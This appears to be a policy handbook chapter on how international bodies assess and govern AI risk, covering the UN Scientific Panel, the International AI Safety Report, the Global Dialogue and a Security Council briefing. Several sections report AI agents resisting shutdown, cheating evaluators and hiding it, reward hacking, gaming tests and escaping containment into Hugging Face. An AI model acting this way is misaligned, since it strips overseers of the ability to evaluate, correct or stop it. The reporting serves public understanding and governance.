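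## How do international scientific panels assess AI risks?

A government has to decide how concerned to be about a test result, but it may not have the staff to weigh one study against another. In a scientific assessment, a group of experts compares the studies for many governments at once. They gather the published evidence, judge how strong it is, and set out where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody knows yet. They don't run their own tests or recommend policies.

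Two international efforts assess AI risks. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) works under a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### From studies to findings

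The usual model for these panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its reports include a confidence level for their main findings, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well the studies agree. This lets ministers quickly see which findings to rely on.

The UN Panel's wording is looser. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that scientists can't yet say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. Elsewhere it puts conflicting results side by side. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that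 the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the panel doesn't grade either result, so readers can't tell how much weight to give each one.

Bengio said at the launch that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Ressa gave a more practical reason, saying that a report without recommendations is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to a United Nations transcript.

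The panel doesn't always keep to this. Its preliminary report describes a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems as the "most urgent governance shift required", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. Both statements come close to recommendations, and the second favours the UN, which created the panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, is free to give advice, and at the launch he told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

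### The Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report after the Bletchley summit. It funds the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, dates the first full edition to January 2025, before the Paris summit. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi.

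More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The report covers only general-purpose AI and sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Its main findings were:

- **Abilities.** Models had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and working on their own, but still failed at some tasks that look simple.
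- **Biological weapons.** Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** There was more evidence of attackers using AI in real operations.
- **Testing.** Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release had become less reliable.
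- **Company practice.** Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntary.

When asked in New Delhi what had changed since the 2025 edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later, the public learned that such agents had broken into Hugging Face. The British institute's later reporting on Anthropic's models also supports the finding about unreliable tests.

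### Resolution 79/325

The UN Panel began as a proposal from experts whom Guterres had appointed to advise on AI. In September 2024 they called for a scientific body modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Member states accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy, but took almost another year to agree on the panel's terms.

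The terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which states adopted on 26 August 2025 without a vote. It created both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance. For the panel, it sets out the following:

- **Task.** The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. It can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Military AI is outside its mandate.
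- **Members.** Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- **Leadership.** The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so.
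- **Money.** The UN supports the panel from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

The resolution sets no voting rule or other method for the panel to make decisions, no procedure for outside review of drafts and no test for when a conflict of interest should exclude someone. It requires donations to be made public, but not members' disclosures. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, before the first members finish their terms.

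Ressa told reporters at the launch that the panel's members come from 37 countries and include physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the donors listed in the panel's first report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private foundation. The panel is meant to speak for every region, but it depends on three wealthy countries and one foundation for its extra money.

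### The preliminary report of July 2026

The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they released their preliminary report on 1 July. It has findings in seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | AI is shifting from chatbots to agents, and tests are struggling to keep up | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
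| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring real gains where people have the skills and infrastructure to use them | Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice exercises but worse when tested later |
| Economy | Gains need investment in skills and reorganisation, and nobody knows who will receive them | Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of about ten |
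| Security, systems and environment | AI is developing faster than people can reduce its risks | Attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time |
| Human rights, information and democracy | The way systems target and amplify content matters more than any single output | False claims by AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People use chatbots for companionship and mental health far ahead of the safety evidence | Chatbots gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions in studies of mental health use |
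| Governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure their real effects | Some have no way of measuring results, and others count only what goes in |

On loss of control, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

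The breadth is useful to a health or education ministry that would not read a report on AI safety, but it leaves little room for each subject. The security chapter covers cyberattacks, deceptive models, fake videos, water use and electronic waste in a few pages.

The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, Ressa said, and it shows signs of haste. According to the summary, "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, whereas the chapter on the economy puts roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The error doesn't affect the argument, but outside reviewers would probably have caught it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls the report preliminary and says its first comprehensive one is due in 2027.

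### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but clear proof of a danger may come too late to prevent it. The 2025 Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma", and the UN Panel also uses the term. Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may expose them to harm they can't undo. For example, if a developer lets people download a model that later proves dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

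The panel published on 1 July 2026, with figures that stop in May. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent reach the internet during testing, but the public did not hear about the break-in at Hugging Face until two weeks after publication. Some of the best evidence for the panel's warning about agents therefore already existed inside a company when the panel issued it.

The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get evidence sooner, though someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. Evaluators can test agents in changing, realistic environments rather than with fixed questions. Researchers can look inside models for signs of dishonesty, if developers give them access. Developers and governments can also track how systems behave after release, partly through incident databases such as the OECD's.

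A campaigner could misuse the dilemma to justify almost any restriction by arguing that proof will come too late. It is a better argument for cheap, easily reversed steps, such as incident reporting, than for a ban. Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to particular results. Some developers already have thresholds that trigger a response, but they set these themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

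Consensus reports also tend to be late to include new and disputed dangers. Ressa described the preliminary report as the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. That scrutiny makes the report harder to dismiss as alarmist.

### The September brief on misaligned agents

Thematic briefs let the UN Panel respond faster. The Panel released the first one on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met. It covers misalignment, which here means that AI agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

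*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. It reports that AI agents communicated across test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps. The panel traces such behaviour partly to training. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to get them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or to interfere with the scoring itself, which they call reward tampering.

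The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in a real system that summer.

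People stopped the agents, but the panel warns that this does not guarantee they could stop more capable ones. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger but makes no recommendations, leaving governments to decide what to do.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel misread the case and that the system did what its makers had built it to do. They say that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few limits, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They would treat the break-in as a failure of security and oversight, for which a company can be legally liable even if it remains unsettled whether AI might one day escape human control.

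Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply a humanlike mind, but it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training data and the situation, so nobody should infer motives from it.

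The complaint about language is fair, and the panel could fix it in the edited version. The larger argument is less convincing. The press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson, so the panel hasn't ignored the company's part. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they hid what they were doing. In the British institute's simulations of its own incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved more than other companies' models, which suggests that the model matters as well as the test environment. A company can be liable for both, since it trained the model and built the environment.

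### Credibility and legitimacy

The IPCC gives governments a formal role in its process, and their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Two UN bodies, for weather and the environment, 1988 |
| Authors | More than 100 contributors, led by Bengio | 40 appointed members | Hundreds of scientists |
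| Main funding | UK government | UN resources and voluntary donations | Voluntary contributions from governments |
| Governments' role in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | No power of approval | They review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Timetable | About once a year, before AI summits | Once a year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and governments can use it to weaken sentences they dislike, but they can't easily dismiss a sentence later if they have approved it. AI changes too fast for a six-year assessment cycle. A report begun before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would only now be nearing publication.

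In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a choice between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Scientists are credible when they are free to publish what governments would rather not hear, and too much government involvement damages the science. But governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that represents them and responds to their priorities, and with too little involvement the findings can be irrelevant to policy.

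According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say over its membership. Wealthy countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. He says the two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. Oweke negotiated for one side, but the text of the resolution supports his claim that it is vague. In the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval.

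Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. States also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because the agencies compete with one another for mandates and donors. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The resolution did not rule out this arrangement, though by Oweke's account states had tried to avoid it. The panel says that the secretariat doesn't direct its science and that its findings don't need UN approval.

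The panel leans toward credibility over government endorsement. It can publish within weeks and no government can edit its text, but none has endorsed it. A government that dislikes a finding can ignore it with few consequences, and the United States already opposes the panel.

### Company ties, overlap and private evidence

Four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, and Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. He points out that critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The panel also has a tie to Chinese industry through Jian Wang, one of its two Chinese members, who founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a research laboratory.

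The panel's defenders can reply that four people are a small minority and that much of the expertise is in companies, which produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The four members' influence also depends on how the panel makes decisions. Ressa called the preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on", which would give every member something close to a veto. The report's disclaimer refers only to "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point. A published decision rule and members' disclosures would do much to answer the objection.

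The two assessments cover many of the same dangers, share a leader in Bengio and compete for the same specialists' time. The UN Panel argues that other assessments are limited by geography, subject or a lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. It also covers benefits and social effects that the Safety Report leaves out, and its members come from countries with little say in other forums. A second assessment is valuable when it is independent, so Bengio's role in both weakens the case for having two. Because he has campaigned for years on loss of control, agreement between the two on that subject is also weaker evidence than it appears. Both have enough other contributors, however, that neither report is simply his view.

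Private evidence is the hardest of the three problems. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but AI researchers often can't examine an unreleased model or a company's logs. The panel found that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Under Resolution 79/325, the panel synthesises existing research and has no right to demand anything more. It would have had little to assess in its September brief if two companies had not published accounts and OpenAI had not let METR investigate.

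Assessors can rely less on what companies tell them by using the national institutes' published tests, research on models that anyone can download, and incidents that outsiders discover. They can also state which conclusions depend on a company's unverified claims, so that governments at least know which evidence to ask for.

### Who uses the assessments

So far, the visible uses of the panels' work are mostly in advice and debate. The United Nations University cites the 2025 Safety Report in a policy brief. The National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon took up the UN Panel's warning about agents within two weeks, in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026). This is an example of a public body using the panel's work in a country with no frontier developer and no AI safety institute in the Network. Neither document is a law or a binding decision.

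A citation in a law would be only modest evidence of a report's influence, because legislators often cite reports that support what they already meant to do. It would be stronger evidence if a government changed a draft rule or funded a kind of test because of a particular finding.

The next report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will go to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The meeting's co-chairs have to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, so states will have the panel's evidence when they negotiate a text.

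## What can the United Nations do about AI safety?

The UN can adopt resolutions, run forums, write standards and, through the Security Council, place legal duties on every member state. The Security Council has not yet used that power for AI safety. Even a binding decision would apply to companies only through their governments.

### What legal force do UN decisions have?

Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions bind the UN itself, for instance when they create a body or set a budget, but they are only recommendations to states. The Assembly could therefore create the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue through Resolution 79/325, but it can't require a government to test a model. Its 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which members adopted without a vote, is also not binding on states.

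The Security Council is smaller and more powerful than the General Assembly. It has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two years. Under the UN Charter, every member state must carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to peace. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

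The Council can also require states to control what people and companies do inside their borders. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could in principle require states to license frontier developers. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and either country could veto the resolution.

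### UNESCO and the ITU

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the most widely adopted text on AI ethics. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation calls for human oversight, safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, and it opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also says that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

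The Recommendation isn't binding, but UNESCO asks members to report on their progress every four years. It also offers them a method for assessing whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI, which dozens of countries have used, and another for assessing the ethical impact of a particular AI system.

The text is of limited use for frontier safety. States adopted it a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities and offers no method for testing whether a model deceives its evaluators. The United States was also not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

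The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its members include companies and universities as well as governments. Its rules on radio frequencies are a binding treaty, because countries that ignored them would disrupt one another's signals. Its technical standards for AI are voluntary, and much of its other work on AI is bringing people together. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, the ITU organises the yearly AI for Good Global Summit with the Swiss government and over 50 UN partners.

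The work of UN bodies in this area overlaps a good deal. In July 2025 the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" with 53 UN entities (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, 2025). Less than seven weeks later, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU then offered the conclusions of its own dialogue, the "Ten Pillars", as input to the General Assembly's.

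As a compromise, the first Global Dialogue took place alongside the ITU's summit, and the ITU and UNESCO jointly coordinated its secretariat, working with the UN's digital technology office. According to a United Nations transcript, the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, introduced the session on safety and also described its own project on making AI systems work together.

The agencies may simply be cooperating, since each has relevant expertise. But two dialogues with almost the same name also fit Tony Oweke's account of agencies competing for mandates and donors. The duplication is hardest on small governments, which may have only one official to follow all these meetings.

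### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all UN members and, after registration, to companies, researchers and civil-society organisations. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, estimates total attendance at more than 3,000 and counts over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, puts total attendance at more than 4,200.

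The organisers divided the discussion into four thematic groups, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists as:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- unequal access to AI, and how to build countries' capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether different countries' approaches are compatible
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

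Guterres set out four priorities in his opening speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. On safety, one of the four, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access, with independent oversight.

His second priority was "red lines". He said that machines can inform important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, but that humans must make those decisions. He also called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, though the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

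The third was capacity. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and Guterres promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in capacity for developing countries was a "rounding error" by comparison.

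The fourth was transparency. He asked AI companies to publish their systems' carbon, water and land use and to run data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He didn't include publishing safety tests under this heading, though a safety researcher might expect it.

### What the delegations agreed on

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It is their account of the meeting, not a text that states negotiated, and they describe its main findings as areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four:

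1. AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, and closing them will take sustained investment.
3. Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
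4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four points deals with testing frontier models, reporting incidents or keeping control of AI agents, even though safety had its own thematic group. The points also contain no prohibitions. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*, civil-society groups had asked the co-chairs to include specific ones, such as a ban on AI that makes it easier to build biological or nuclear weapons.

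The delegations' statements show more disagreement than the list suggests. EJIL: Talk! reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements of Japan and Türkiye. The delegations are probably divided on the third point, although not mentioning human rights isn't the same as opposing them.

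The three scholars also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They think universal access to AI is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. Poorer countries want the technology, and richer ones can offer it without accepting limits on their own companies.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Such understandings would carry more political weight than the summary written by the first Dialogue's co-chairs, because governments would have to accept the wording,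 but they would still not be legally binding. The General Assembly's president appointed the new co-chairs only on 16 October 2026, which left them about six and a half months to prepare.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI before, including in a general debate in September 2025. Its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, a research group cited in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). France held the presidency that month, which gave it considerable influence over the agenda, and no permanent member can veto a procedural decision to discuss a subject.

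The Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to explain why software accidents at private companies belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use to cause harm through cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave a second reason a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that AI models had acted outside the limits their designers set, despite their developers' promises to secure them better, and that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every case.

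The first argument fits more easily within the Council's usual work, which already includes the spread of dangerous weapons. The second is newer, and Barrot's article shows how easily the facts can get confused. He describes Anthropic models that created false identities to spread malicious code although they were not supposed to have internet access. This description mixes up the British institute's test, where internet access was deliberate, with Anthropic's own tests, where it was accidental. Such a mistake may do little harm in a minister's article, but the Council would need a reliable account of an incident before acting on it.

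Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined remotely. Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN Panel. Xinhua and Stanciuc report that they all asked for better incident reporting, but their other requests differed.

| Speaker | Other main proposals |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
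| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; no new systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests; ways for states to verify commitments |
| Delangue | More open-source AI, to spread control beyond a few companies and countries |

A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, so Amodei's example would be the easiest to accept and would probably change the least. His proposal that states verify commitments would change much more, because states would need access to companies' models. Delangue's proposal could conflict with Bengio's, because a licence is hard to enforce once anyone can download a model. Delangue also warned against frightening the public with science-fiction imagery, while Bengio told ambassadors that the dangers were "real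 and imminent".

Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He told the Council that they had said they would slow down if they could, and added, "They can." According to Reuters, Altman argued that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". He was asking governments for rules, but he could follow the standard he had just proposed without waiting for them.

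Governments disagreed more than the speakers did. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, and Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted safe systems, open companies and better protection against accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States warned against a drift toward global governance.

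The meeting was a briefing, in which members listen to speakers and state their positions, and it appears to have produced no resolution. Two permanent members had just objected to international control, so Barrot is optimistic in calling the meeting the first step in an "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI. The more certain result is that the heads of two frontier developers asked for common standards in front of the governments that could impose them, which would make it awkward for either company to oppose such standards later.

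### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It was meant to narrow the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 people attended from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, as 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

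The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

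More computing power in poorer countries could help misuse as well as research, and it isn't a safety measure in itself. Local testing is more clearly linked to safety. The UN Panel published a brief on the subject the day before the summit. AI models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026). A government that can test a model in its own language may find faults that testers in London or San Francisco would miss, though it still couldn't do much about an agent escaping from a laboratory in California.

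Guterres used the summit to ask member states for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. In the UN's account it would include:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries to put all this into practice

Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) report that he urged countries to develop the framework within a year, but the UN quotes him as asking states only to "begin discussions". States could easily do that by November 2027. Setting up an oversight body with access to unreleased models would take far more work, and member states needed almost a year just to agree on the terms of an advisory panel.

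Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he will be gone for nearly all of the year he has allowed. A secretary-general can propose ideas and bring governments together but can't make them negotiate, and his successor may have other priorities. The day after the summit he repeated the request to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the Council that it had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest responsibility.

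Early responses came mainly from governments that already favoured stronger controls. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne welcomed the summit for heeding a call by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister to control frontier models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market.

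Mottley wanted similar terms for small countries. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She would make this a condition of selling the models there. Macron's and Mottley's ideas have an advantage over a UN framework, because a government can impose conditions on sales in its own territory without anyone else's consent. The EU is a large enough market for companies to accept its conditions. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have a better chance of getting companies to agree if it acted with other countries.

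### Does giving every state a voice weaken the result?

Supporters of a UN role point out that AI affects people in countries that had no part in writing the rules. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, since nearly all of them belong to UNESCO and had approved its Recommendation, but most had been absent from the summits and smaller groups. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead for this reason, through a process open to all.

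The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an attempt to shift attention from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. Including more countries also has a practical benefit, because governments are more likely to apply rules they helped to write. This matters because an AI agent can attack computers in any country, including those not invited to join smaller international groups.

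Critics respond that a text everyone can accept will contain only uncontroversial points. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the Dialogue, concedes that inclusiveness gives the Dialogue legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all participants accept. The four points of convergence from Geneva are good evidence for the critics, and so is the UN's slow pace. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, observed after the Council's 2025 debate that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams.

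The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote instead of consensus, so supporters don't have to weaken it to win over one reluctant government. But a majority can't bind the states that disagree. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A strong text on frontier AI would have a similar problem if the United States and China both rejected it, although it could still guide what other countries demand from companies.

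The UN may therefore achieve more by spreading rules than by inventing them. Smaller groups, such as the OECD or the Network of testing institutes, can work out a definition or a test method, and the Dialogue can then let countries outside those groups amend and adopt it. A common definition of an AI incident would be a reasonable test of this approach for May 2027, because it would help every government and not require any company to stop building a model.

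### Three steps the UN could take now

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety group in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they propose three "no regret" steps, which they say have no downside.

First, they want a formal channel for the UN Panel's evidence to reach the governments negotiating before the May meeting. They write that scientists and diplomats currently work separately. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) similarly suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to structure their consultations. This would require few resources, but it could revive the dispute over government influence on the Panel. That risk would be smaller if information flowed mainly from the Panel to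 governments, with the Panel publishing its findings before it answers their questions.

Second, they ask the UN to assemble a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima code, the commitments companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's Recommendation. This would save years of drafting. But they also want to base it on international human rights law, an issue that divided the delegations in Geneva, so agreement is likely to be harder than the label "no regret" implies.

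Third, they want a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to pay for governments, researchers and civil-society groups that can't afford to attend. They would also add a few trials in which regulators from several countries test AI products together, as financial regulators already do.

The fund is the simplest of their proposals. It would help countries that send only one diplomat, who can't follow four thematic groups and may have no technical adviser. Attendance figures don't show this problem because they count a single diplomat as a delegation. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, said at the opening that effective participation takes skills, institutions and money as well as a seat. Donors would have to supply the money soon for it to affect who comes to New York in May.

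Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also believe that companies should release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They leave this out of the three steps, citing the constraints of working at the UN. Such testing would do more for safety than the other proposals, but it would depend on governments that can compel developers to submit to it.

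## When do voluntary texts become binding?

A government that wants to make a developer test its models needs a law, and a good deal of AI law began as text that nobody had to follow. Soft law can acquire force in at least five ways:

- **A legislature copies it.** In Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it.
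- **A regulator accepts it as evidence of compliance.** The EU does this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **A treaty adopts it.** The Council of Europe's AI convention took over the OECD's definition of an AI system.
- **A standards body turns it into a specification.** ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, turns broad ideas such as accountability into requirements that an auditor can check.
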